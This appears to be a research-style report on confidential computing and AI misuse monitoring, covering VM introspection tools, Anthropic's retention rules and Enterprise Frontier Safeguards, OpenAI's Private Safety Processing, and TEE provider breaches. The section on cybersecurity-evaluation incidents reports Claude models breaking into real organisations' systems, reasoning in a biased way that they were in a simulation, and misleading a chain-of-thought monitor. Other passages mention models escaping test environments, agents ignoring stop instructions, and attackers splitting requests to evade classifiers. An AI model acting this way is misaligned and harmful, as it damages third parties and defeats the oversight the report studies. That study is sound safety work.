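*Secure Monitoring of Confidential VMs with Isolated Agents* (Nono and Kourai, 2025) also installs an agent in advance, but the agent sends memory to an intrusion detector in a second confidential virtual machine. This allows continuous automated monitoring without letting cloud staff read the customer's data through the detector. To protect the agent, the paper offers two designs. In the first, the agent runs in the kernel while the customer's software runs in a container, an isolated compartment of the same operating system. This hardly slows the software,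 but the protection fails if an intruder takes over the kernel. In the second, the customer's whole system runs in an inner virtual machine with the agent outside it, which is safer but slower, especially for network and disk access.

*PS-UIE* (2026) pursues prevention instead, with a system for enforcing the integrity of programs in confidential virtual machines.

The main advance of 2026 is *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues), a design for Arm's version of confidential virtual machines. It puts the inspection code in the trusted firmware that manages the protected machines. Customers don't need to change their machines, and an intruder inside one has no agent to attack. The firmware can also set its own scan times, and the host can't distinguish the scans from normal operation. This deals with the early warning that 00SEVen could not prevent. As in 00SEVen, the machine's owner receives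 the results in encrypted form.

RealmEye found a process hidden by one real rootkit and the kernel table it had altered, and on a clean machine its process list matched the system's own. But Qu and colleagues could test it only on a simulator, because no commercial hardware with this Arm feature existed yet. The simulator does not model the processor's caches, so their timings are weak evidence of its speed on real hardware.

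In 2024 Schwarz and Rossow expected that a planned feature of Intel's TDX could support a similar agent, but two years later Qu and colleagues knew of no public work on introspection for TDX. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs run with either AMD or Intel processors, so an AI service may well run on TDX. These tools also examine the main processor's side of the machine. They can find a hidden process or a tampered kernel, but they weren't built to show what a model is doing on the GPU.

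### What remains when the customer is the suspect

None of these systems lets the cloud operator inspect a customer's virtual machine without the customer's consent. With 00SEVen, the customer chooses whether to install the agent, and only the customer can query it. The operator's remaining controls are all outside the virtual machine.

Cloud providers can start by checking customers' identities, but Nertney and Mandakolathur call it impractical to vet every potential user of a public cloud completely. NVIDIA instead works with cloud companies to ensure that a malicious user can't damage a GPU or leave it unusable for the next customer. This protects the cloud company's equipment, but not the people a customer might use it to attack. Providers could reserve thorough checks for customers who rent large amounts of confidential GPU capacity, since they are fewer and could do the most harm. These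 checks would give investigators a name to start from, though they wouldn't catch someone who has stolen a reputable customer's account.

Network limits are stronger because they work regardless of what the software inside is doing. In the default set-up in NVIDIA's *Network and Service Integration*, a confidential AI service accepts encrypted requests only from approved callers. It can connect only to the attestation and key services, file storage and approved applications, and nobody can log in remotely. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* assigns the firewall rules and permitted destinations to the platform operator and its security team. These rules could stop a compromised machine from attacking third parties or sending stolen data to an unknown server. They are much harder to impose on customers who rent a general-purpose machine and expect open internet access. They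 also don't stop a model from sending harmful answers to an approved caller over an approved connection.

Suspension works on any machine, but the order of steps matters. Cutting off the network first contains most outside harm and leaves the memory intact. On a machine with 00SEVen, the owner should still be able to investigate at that point, since the agent has its own channel through the host. Shutting the machine down makes its memory permanently unreadable, even if the operator has saved an encrypted copy. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the hypervisor can't access the keys that encrypt the machine's and the GPU's memory, and that the hardware destroys them at shutdown.

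An operator could also refuse to host a confidential machine unless its attestation matches an approved image. Key services already apply this rule to protected models, but a customer who brings an openly available model doesn't need a key, so the operator would have to enforce the rule itself. The attested measurement would also have to cover enough of the software. Eisoldt, Galanou and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs*, reviewed confidential virtual machines in public clouds and found that the launch measurement on AMD's SEV-SNP typically includes only the virtual firmware, the first program to run at start-up. Two machines with the same measurement could then run entirely different software. A technique called measured direct boot addresses this but requires changes to both the hypervisor and the firmware.

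Somebody would still have to decide which images to approve. For high-assurance deployments, NVIDIA suggests source-code review, outside audits and builds that others can reproduce. That is realistic for an AI company that runs thousands of copies of one image, but much less so for a cloud company with thousands of customers, many of whom chose confidential machines to keep their code private.

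## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and its replacement

An AI company can lose the ability to review its customers' past activity even without special hardware. Under zero data retention (ZDR), it promises not to keep prompts and answers once it has processed a request. The company still handles every message in readable form and can check each one as it passes, but it cannot review them later. Many businesses in regulated industries want these terms. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering them for its most capable models, and five months later it began public testing of a substitute.

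### The terms

The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and first applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards, mainly for cybersecurity and biology. Only approved partners can use Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company would keep prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform offering these models. The change affected only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which could still use older models without retention. By November, the list in Anthropic's *Covered Models* had grown to six with the addition of versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each model.

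Automated systems scan the stored records. Under the June terms, an employee could read a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers did the reading. Their tools blocked copying and downloading, and a log they could not alter recorded every access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it.

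The current wording, in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, keeps the approved reviewers and the log but is slightly weaker elsewhere. It gives a flag as an example of what can lead to human review, whereas the June version listed two permitted reasons. It also omits the sentence about copying and downloading.

ZDR had always allowed Anthropic to keep some data. Anthropic tells ZDR customers that it retains the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that label messages as harmful or harmless. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may also keep ZDR customers' flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. The June rule therefore mattered mostly for messages that automated checks had not flagged when they came in.

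### Misuse that no single message reveals

Anthropic keeps those messages because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, sessions or accounts. OpenAI agrees. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of a person who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Network defenders ask questions like these every day. Together the questions look more like preparation for a break-in, although a consultant hired to test the company's defences might ask them too. The combination is a reason to look more closely, which requires the text of the conversations.

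Checks on single requests work best when a request is harmful on its own, such as one asking for working malware. A classifier can then block the answer before it goes out, which a stored record can't do. These checks get weaker as an attacker splits the work into smaller, more innocent-looking requests.

One of Anthropic's examples is less convincing than Houze's. Anthropic describes attackers who send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. The version that succeeds may look harmless to a classifier, but many of the failures probably won't, and Anthropic keeps classifier results even under ZDR. Counting each account's flagged prompts might expose this kind of attack without storing the text.

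Stolen accounts make a better case. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from its business customers. Requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Account data would expose some thieves, for instance through a jump in volume or connections from a new country, but a careful thief would avoid both. The remaining clue would be a change in the subject of the requests, which a monitor can't detect without the earlier ones.

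AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, add to the problem because they can split up work by themselves. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Any single session may not have contained the whole plan. The case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

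It is harder to establish how much of this happens among ZDR customers. Anthropic also justifies the rule by pointing to state-sponsored espionage, including a campaign that it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. But Anthropic announced in November 2025, seven months before the rule, that it had thwarted that attack (Smith, 2025). The case is a good reason to keep records in general, but weaker evidence that companies with ZDR, which Anthropic has to approve individually, were hiding similar attacks. In explaining the rule, Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks ZDR concealed, and it could hardly know, since the records that would show them don't exist.

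Anthropic also does not explain why it chose 30 days. Help Net Security notes that the company argues for storing data "for a meaningful period of time" but does not claim that detection requires 30 days. Any fixed window favors attackers patient enough to outlast it.

### Records after an incident

The suspects so far have been people, but a model can also do harm that its user never asked for. Anthropic investigated such incidents in the summer of 2026. They happened in its own tests, where the retention rule did not apply, but they show what investigators can do with complete records.

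On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and reached another company's systems. Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests two days later. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 test runs and within a day found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in Irregular's test environment had left them connected. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the transcripts (the stored records of what a model read, wrote and did), the break-ins might never have been discovered.

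Even with the transcripts, the first search missed an incident from January. Anthropic found it in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

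The earliest incidents in the July report went back to April, and the fourth was about seven months old when Anthropic found it. Anthropic would have lost that evidence if it had deleted unflagged transcripts after 30 days, as it does with customers' data.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains how the investigators used the records. They worked in four ways:

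- They read each model's actions alongside its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.
- They stopped a copy of the run at a chosen point and asked the model questions about its situation.
- They edited copies of the transcript, for example to make the outside world look more obviously real, and let the model continue to see whether it behaved differently.
- They examined the model's internal activity for signs that it was processing something other than what it wrote.

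All four methods need a readable transcript, and the last three also need access to the model. Each method has limits. Models don't write down everything that influences them, their answers depend on how someone words the question, and the tools for reading internal activity can produce false explanations.

The extra work changed Anthropic's conclusion. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Investigators later showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the evidence from its run, one piece at a time and out of context, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. In the edited transcripts, stronger hints that the targets were real made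 the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not significantly change what it did. It mostly stopped only after an unambiguous statement that it was on the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. If Anthropic had kept only a summary based on the model's own account, investigators would probably have seen the model's claim that it was in a simulation but not the evidence against that claim.

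Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably, and the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. This supports the use of checks that need no stored data. But new monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. If only the monitor's verdict had been kept, the record would have shown no sign of a problem.

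If a similar incident began with a ZDR customer's agent, the victim's logs would show the damage, and Anthropic might have some classifier results. The customer might also have chosen to keep its own logs. Without the customer's logs, investigators would struggle to tell whether the customer had ordered the attack or the model had gone beyond its instructions. They would need to know this to determine who was responsible and whether other customers' agents might do the same thing.

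### What customers objected to

In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that its 30-day retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules, but called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". OpenAI did not adopt a similar rule and instead previewed Private Safety Processing, which runs safety checks on data that OpenAI's staff cannot read.

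The rule's rollout on Amazon Bedrock was also confusing. InfoQ (2026) reported that Amazon revoked access to both models after three days, at Anthropic's request, because of a US export control directive. Customers who had already turned on data sharing for the models had to turn it off again. Fable later returned to Bedrock with the retention rule still in place.

Customers mostly accepted the argument for monitoring. Their larger objection was to who would hold and read the records. A bank that lets a new company store sensitive data may have to notify its own customers, change contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audits. Other rules restrict who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Many companies already had staff trained and cleared to see such material, and wanted them to do any human review.

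### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September 2026 after consulting more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Help Net Security fairly describes these customers as a self-selected group of large buyers. Under the new system, customers can decide independently whether to store the records themselves, whether to hold the encryption keys and whether to rule out human review by Anthropic.

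With all three options on, Anthropic sends the record of each exchange to cloud storage that the customer rents and controls with its own keys and access rules. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated monitors check a rolling window of these records for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that exceed their users' intentions. When the monitors find a suspicious pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. This is a safety signal, a short alert that leaves a protected system without the content that triggered it. The customer's security team can collect the alert from storage or feed it into its usual alert software, then open the customer's records to see what happened.

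| | Ordinary ZDR | 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | Nobody, except for flagged content | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer |
| Monitoring across requests | Classifier results only | Stored text | Stored text |
| Who can review a flagged conversation | Anthropic, if it kept the content | A few approved reviewers | The customer's staff |
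| Who acts on an alert | Anthropic | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer |

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards changes who holds the records, but it is not confidential computing. The servers that run the model still handle prompts in readable form, and the monitors need readable text. Company policy and access controls keep staff out of the data, whereas a TEE would use hardware. The customer's storage logs can show when an outside system opened the records, but not what it did with them. The announcement also doesn't offer remote attestation of the monitoring program.

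The arrangement has advantages for oversight over a sealed system. The monitors can read the text and compare it over time, and Anthropic can improve the monitors without asking each customer to approve a new measurement. After an incident, there is a readable record if the customer has kept it and agrees to share it.

According to Anthropic's documentation, its service for large batches of requests does not accept new jobs under the new scheme, and its hosted agent service, Claude Managed Agents, won't run sessions. A company that wants Anthropic to host its agents must therefore run them outside the scheme, where Anthropic keeps the transcripts until the customer deletes them.

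### Where the rollout stands

Anthropic opened a public beta in late November 2026. According to Pogorelec, it supports Anthropic's own platform, that platform's version on Amazon's cloud, Amazon Bedrock, and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. On Bedrock and in Google's own version of the service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment.

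The June rule is still the default, despite headlines such as *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). In early December, Anthropic's documentation required 30-day retention for all six models unless a customer had joined the new scheme or had special authorisation. The Stack was more accurate in September, reporting that monitoring would continue while customers took control of storage.

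Anthropic has also let eligible customers use Fable with ZDR while they wait. On Bedrock, this lasts until 31 December 2026, after which Amazon will keep all traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. In the meantime, these customers have the privacy they wanted, and nobody can compare their requests over time. This exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that such monitoring is essential. The company limits the risk by selecting the customers, restricting them to their own internal applications and reserving the right to withdraw the offer if they misuse it. But without stored text, it must rely mainly on its real-time classifiers to detect misuse.

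### Alerts that reach the wrong people

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's credentials, the bank knows who should have access, can cancel the stolen key, and has every reason to do so quickly. The same is true if an agent starts attacking the bank's own databases.

A dishonest employee is a harder case. Large companies already monitor for dishonest staff, and an alert about someone in another department should reach people who want to stop them. Monitoring may fail if the suspect runs the alert queue or administers the storage, because that person could close the case or delete the evidence. Ordinary security practice offers some protection. A company can keep the records in storage that nobody can alter for a set period and send a copy of every alert to its internal auditors. Anthropic could in principle store only a cryptographic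 fingerprint of each record, not the text, and use it to prove later that a customer had changed the record.

These measures all assume that the customer is honest. If the customer is the abuser, it learns from the alert that its activity has been noticed, and has time to change its methods or move elsewhere. Anthropic wrote in September that flags go directly to customers and "their people take it from there". A bank would find this reassuring, but it works poorly against a front company. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement whether it would also act on a serious alert, or on a series of alerts that the customer ignored. Even a count of unresolved alerts, with no content attached, would let Anthropic demand an explanation and suspend an account that failed to give one.

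Anthropic still decides who is eligible and can block individual requests that its classifiers recognise as dangerous. Its general right to keep flagged content for up to two years could also help, if it extends to flags raised under the new scheme. But none of these controls is a good substitute for a human reviewer outside the company when each request looks innocent, which is the situation the June rule was meant to address.

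A campaign that uses several customers' accounts may also be hard to detect. Anthropic promises monitoring "across time and accounts", but its announcement does not specify whether the monitors can combine records from different companies. An attacker with keys stolen from three firms might leave only a harmless-looking fragment of the attack in each firm's records. If one firm uses Claude through Amazon and another through Google, different companies also run the monitors, and someone would have to compare their findings to see the attack.

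## OpenAI's safety checks on data its staff cannot read

OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some misuse shows up only across several requests, but it let its business customers keep zero data retention. On 19 August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's exchanges with the model. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of any problem it finds. They can suspend a customer based on that alert, but they can't read the exchanges that triggered it.

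Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The system is for approved business customers and does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention. OpenAI began a phased rollout on 22 September.

### From request to alert

OpenAI's announcement gives the outline. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by an AI consultancy, adds the mechanics from OpenAI's implementation guide. For a customer with ZDR, the process goes like this:

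1. The customer sets up storage in its own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account, where OpenAI's system can write records.
2. The customer sends a request. OpenAI's servers run the model, and a safety classifier checks that single exchange, as it already did under ordinary ZDR.
3. If the classifier refers the exchange for a closer look, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and the answer and writes them to the customer's storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a pointer to the record, but no copy.
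4. Automated checks examine related exchanges together. They look for people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, work across several accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. They also look for AI agents that carry on after someone has told them to stop.
5. When the checks find something, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets a safety signal containing only a category and a severity.
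6. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own systems and may choose to show OpenAI the content.

Customers can also manage their own encryption keys. If they do, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record, according to Convective. But the automated checks need readable text, so OpenAI's software must be able to read the record even if its employees can't. Convective advises buyers to notice that OpenAI's promise concerns "personnel", which leaves automated systems free to process the content.

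It therefore matters how OpenAI keeps its staff from reading the data. In its announcement and data documentation, OpenAI describes encryption, customer-held keys and limits on access, but does not mention a TEE or remote attestation in connection with Private Safety Processing. As with Anthropic's scheme, the customer's storage logs can show when an outside system opened a record, but not what it did with the text.

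Step 3 also limits what the checks can find. Anthropic's replacement scheme sends a record of every exchange to the customer's storage, whereas OpenAI's system stores only the exchanges that the classifier refers or the sampling rule selects. Suppose the rule picked one exchange in 50 at random (an invented figure, since Convective gives no rate). An attacker who split a job into 100 innocent-looking requests would leave about two records on average, and would have a 13% chance of leaving none. The software can't connect parts of a plan that it hasn't stored. OpenAI could fill the gaps by having the classifier refer anything slightly unusual, but the system would then store more text from innocent customers.

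### When OpenAI's staff can look

US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Your data*, a classifier scans the images and files that customers submit. If it detects possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, even when the customer has zero data retention (ZDR). This is the only kind of alert under the scheme that OpenAI's staff can check for mistakes by looking at the flagged content.

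The exception applies only to images, so it would not let an employee read a conversation in which someone plans a cyberattack. But it shows that OpenAI's servers have every request in readable form when it arrives, and that the company can keep a copy whenever its rules require it. For other kinds of content, a ZDR customer relies on OpenAI not to change its rules.

OpenAI can also tell a customer in writing that certain models no longer come with ZDR, under an arrangement called Private Retention (formerly Eyes Off). It then keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, which may include flagged content and a sample of requests, and excludes them from human review unless the law requires otherwise. In August, OpenAI had described a planned option of this kind in which the customer would control the keys and OpenAI's staff would have no copy. The documentation doesn't specify who holds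 the keys under Private Retention. The legal exception suggests that somebody other than the customer may be able to decrypt the logs, or that OpenAI wants to keep that possible.

Safety Retention goes further. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from a customer for certain models, keep whatever its classifiers flag and have employees read it. This is the company's best tool against a customer it suspects, but OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing first, which would warn a front company. Employees also see only what the classifiers flag, so they could still miss the harmless-looking parts of a plan.

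### A hundred abusive requests in ten million

An invented example shows how little a category and a severity may tell OpenAI. Suppose customers have 10 million interactions with its models, and 100 of them are abusive. A detector catches 99% of the abusive interactions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. (OpenAI's announcement contains no error rates, so the real figures could be better or worse.)

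The detector flags 99 of the 100 abusive interactions. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, or about 10,000, so only about one alert in 102 is real.

Most of the alerts are false because abuse is so rare. Before the detector runs, the odds that an interaction is abusive are 1 to 99,999. The detector is 990 times as likely to flag an abusive interaction as a harmless one (99% divided by 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 990, to roughly 1 to 101. For even half the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless interaction in 100,000, a hundred times fewer than in the example.

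A company that can read the flagged conversations could review all of the roughly 10,100 alerts, though the work would be tedious. At five minutes each, one reviewer would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks. OpenAI's staff would receive the same number of alerts but could not read the conversations behind them. If they suspended an account for every alert, they would act on about a hundred harmless interactions for each abusive one. They could instead wait for customers to come forward with an explanation, but they would hear mainly from honest customers.

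The severity rating would help if it separated true alerts from false ones. If the detector rated 90 of the 99 true alerts as severe, but only 100 of the 10,000 false ones, nearly half of the severe alerts would be real. The rating may not separate them that well, because a harmless question that looks enough like an attack to trigger the detector may well look like a serious attack.

Counting alerts by account is more promising. If the 10 million interactions came from 10,000 accounts with 1,000 interactions each, an innocent account would get one false alert on average. If the errors were random, its chance of getting eight or more would be about one in 100,000. An abuser who made all 100 abusive requests from one account would set off about 99 alerts and stand out, but if 100 abusers made one request each, OpenAI could not distinguish them from innocent users.

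In practice, however, false alerts are not random. A company that tests its clients' network defences often asks about break-ins, so it would trigger far more of them than a bakery. OpenAI approves its ZDR customers individually, so it can identify such a company and expect many cybersecurity alerts from its account. But that allowance would also make it easier for a dishonest employee there to avoid detection.

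Many business customers also build OpenAI's models into products with thousands of users. An alert's category and severity don't identify which user caused it, and cutting off the customer would cut off every user. OpenAI makes customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, so in practice it needs the customer to find the culprit.

The example treats each interaction separately, whereas Private Safety Processing is meant to examine related ones together. That context should remove many false alerts, such as one raised by a question about a software flaw when the next ten questions are about how to fix it. But OpenAI will find it hard to measure the improvement. A company normally improves a detector by having people read a sample of alerts and mark the mistakes. Here OpenAI would learn about mistakes mostly from customers who choose to share content, and abusers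 have no reason to do that. It can also test the detector on invented conversations and on traffic from customers without ZDR, whose logs it keeps for 30 days by default. But hospitals and banks that insist on ZDR may use the models quite differently, so the error rate for them could differ.

### Comparison with Anthropic

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, compared OpenAI's preview with Anthropic's original 30-day rule in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report. In his account, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's position with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The table compares that scheme, when all its privacy options are on, to Private Safety Processing for a ZDR customer.

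| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | The customer, for flagged and sampled exchanges | The customer, for every exchange |
| Who holds the keys | The customer can add its own, without which OpenAI's key is not enough | The customer |
| Who gets the alerts | The customer in full, OpenAI as a category and severity | The customer |
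| Who can cut off access | OpenAI, which uses the alert to decide, and the customer for its own users | Anthropic in general, though it has not explained whether it would act on these alerts, and the customer for its own users |

OpenAI's design works better when the customer is the abuser, because the alert reaches somebody outside the customer's control and an account that keeps producing severe alerts can lose access even if the customer ignores them. But the customer also sees the alert, so it knows that OpenAI has been warned. Anthropic's design is more likely to detect an attack made up of innocent-looking steps, because its software has the complete history.

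Neither company offers these protections for all its products. OpenAI excludes its services for hosting customers' agents and for processing large batches of requests from both ZDR and Private Retention. It keeps abuse logs from the hosted agents for 30 days and the agents' stored data until somebody deletes it. Long tasks that run on the agent service therefore leave the readable records that an investigator would want. A customer can still have ZDR if it runs its own agent and only calls the model through OpenAI's standard interface.

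### Appeals and incidents

Sai Deep Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, and previously built systems at Google to detect Android malware. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, he argued that privacy technology can support strong safety checks without routine human access to users' data. His abstract also lists challenges for such systems, without elaborating on them: trust boundaries, operational trade-offs, appeals, incidents and software updates. OpenAI's published terms show why each would be difficult.

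Appealing a suspension means giving up some of the privacy the customer signed up for. Suppose OpenAI suspends a hospital over a biological weapons alert, but the flagged conversation was about treating an infection. The hospital has the full alert and can find the exchange, but it may need legal permission to show patient records to OpenAI. It also has to act before the stored record expires, unless it has kept a copy elsewhere.

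OpenAI has the opposite problem when it judges an appeal, because the customer selects what to share and could leave out or alter the damning parts. OpenAI's index offers some protection, since an employee could use it to list the records that should exist and ask about any that are missing. Convective does not mention fingerprints of the records, which would also expose alterations.

The index is also useful outside appeals, because the customer controls the storage that the checks depend on. If records disappear before their 30 days are up, or OpenAI's system suddenly can't decrypt them, OpenAI could treat that as a warning and suspend ZDR until the customer explains. The cause may be innocent, such as a storage failure or a badly written deletion rule. Tetali may have in mind the operational trade-off that such faults create. If OpenAI refuses requests whenever the customer's storage is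 unavailable, a minor fault could stop a hospital's software from working, but if it lets them through, the checks have a gap that may go unnoticed.

Investigating an incident requires more information than detecting one, and Anthropic's investigators relied on complete transcripts. Under Private Safety Processing, the stored record of a long agent task may be missing exchanges that the classifier did not flag and the sampling rule did not select. Gogia told CBINEWS that the system is not a forensic record for businesses and that OpenAI had never claimed it was. He also said that ZDR makes customers responsible for forensic work. Companies that give agents access to important systems should therefore keep their own full logs, for longer than 30 days if their privacy rules allow it.

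OpenAI also needs to know when its own model is at fault. If a new version tended to ignore instructions to stop, OpenAI would see more alerts in that category across many customers. That rise could justify withdrawing the version before anyone had read a transcript. But false alerts would hide a small rise. With 10,000 random false alerts per period, as in the invented example, the total would typically vary by about 100 between periods. OpenAI couldn't distinguish a fault that added 99 real alerts from this normal variation, but one that added 1,000 would be obvious. To repair the model, OpenAI's engineers would still need at least a few customers to show them what had happened.

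### Private Inference

Private Safety Processing limits who can read stored records, but OpenAI's ordinary servers still handle the prompt in readable form while the model is answering. OpenAI intends to change that with Private Inference, a form of confidential inference that runs the model in what OpenAI calls attested confidential environments. OpenAI introduced the product on 29 September and began testing it with a small group of business customers on 25 November, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI lists it as an alpha, an early test version, and has given no date for general release. The company is still adding the confidential computing capacity that a wider rollout would need.

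OpenAI presents Private Inference and Private Safety Processing as two parts of a business package called Private Intelligence. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the safety checks run inside the protected environment. Faisal calls Private Safety Processing a companion system but doesn't address where it runs, and neither does 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), a Chinese news report based on OpenAI's product page. Tetali's abstract is a hint that OpenAI has considered running them there, since he names confidential computing and attestation among the technologies that can support safety checks. However, he was describing what he called an open area of exploration, not this product.

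The location of the checks determines how much oversight OpenAI keeps:

- If they run inside the TEE, they can read the same plain text as the model and block a dangerous answer before it leaves. Only the safety signal has to come out. Attestation could also cover the checking software, so that a customer would know which version was reading its data.
- If they run on ordinary servers, the TEE has to send readable text out to them. OpenAI's systems would then have the data that Private Inference is supposed to withhold.
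- If OpenAI doesn't check these requests at all, it is left with account details, times and volumes. It would know about as much as a cloud operator knows about a confidential virtual machine.

Checks that look across several requests need access to earlier exchanges. A TEE loses its memory when it shuts down, so the system has to store those exchanges elsewhere in encrypted form and retrieve them for each check. Customer-controlled storage could hold them, but the accounts of Private Inference don't describe such a connection. They also don't explain how OpenAI would handle a suspected child abuse image. OpenAI requires manual review of such images even for customers with ZDR or Private Retention, but a person can't review an image that never leaves the TEE in readable form.

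A trust boundary, the first item on Tetali's list, separates the parts of a system that a user has to trust from the parts that could be hostile without doing damage. With Private Inference, users would no longer have to trust OpenAI's administrators. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* notes that users of such services still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring itself. The monitoring is a particular concern because it reads everything and is allowed to send something out. If its software could attach a few sentences of the conversation to an alert, the other protections would do much less to keep the conversation private.

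The boundary also affects what a court can obtain. According to the same post, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit. If the customer holds the records and the keys, a court could still order OpenAI to hand over its index and alerts, but it would have to get the conversations from the customer. Police investigating an abusive customer would also have to get the records from that customer, who might already have deleted them.

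Meta has already faced some of these problems in Private Processing, the service that runs AI features for WhatsApp in TEEs. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* covers host monitoring, structured logs, GPU metrics and remote diagnostics, so engineers can still have some information when something breaks, even if the content is sealed. For software updates, Meta relies on a public record. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the user's device compares the service's measurements with a third-party ledger and connects only to code that satisfies Meta's transparency guarantee.

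Safety checks are harder to fit into such a system than most software, because they have to change as attackers change. Every new version of a check inside a TEE has a new measurement. If each customer had to approve it first, a slow customer could still be running an outdated check weeks after OpenAI had learned about a new kind of attack. If OpenAI could replace the check whenever it liked, customers would have to trust that no update made the software send out more data. A ledger like Meta's allows quick updates and keeps a record of each one, but it doesn't show what the new code does. Going by the published description of Private Safety Processing, its customers don't get even that record, and OpenAI can change the checks overnight without anyone's approval.

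## The NEAR AI and Phala breaches of November 2026

Smaller companies were already selling confidential inference when OpenAI began its test in late November 2026, and intruders had just broken into two of them, NEAR AI and Phala. Both companies run AI models in TEEs and offer attestations as evidence that they keep their privacy promises. NEAR AI tells users that the TEE shuts out everyone, including NEAR AI.

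Neither company appears to have hidden anything deliberately. The breaches show how much a provider, its investigators and outside reviewers could learn about a sealed system when they were all trying to.

### How the two services failed

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), dated 9 November, traces the break-in to a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs models on the company's servers. The flaw let an intruder run their own code on one of those servers. Miller (2026), who audits private inference services as a volunteer, reviews both incidents in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. He finds that NEAR AI had never set a password for SGLang's administrative functions.

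The hostile code ran inside the protected environment, and nothing in NEAR AI's report suggests the hardware failed. Because the weakness was in the published software, a customer who checked the attestation on 8 November would probably have found nothing wrong, even though an intruder could read requests on the server. NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing does not protect against vulnerabilities in the software running inside the protected environment.

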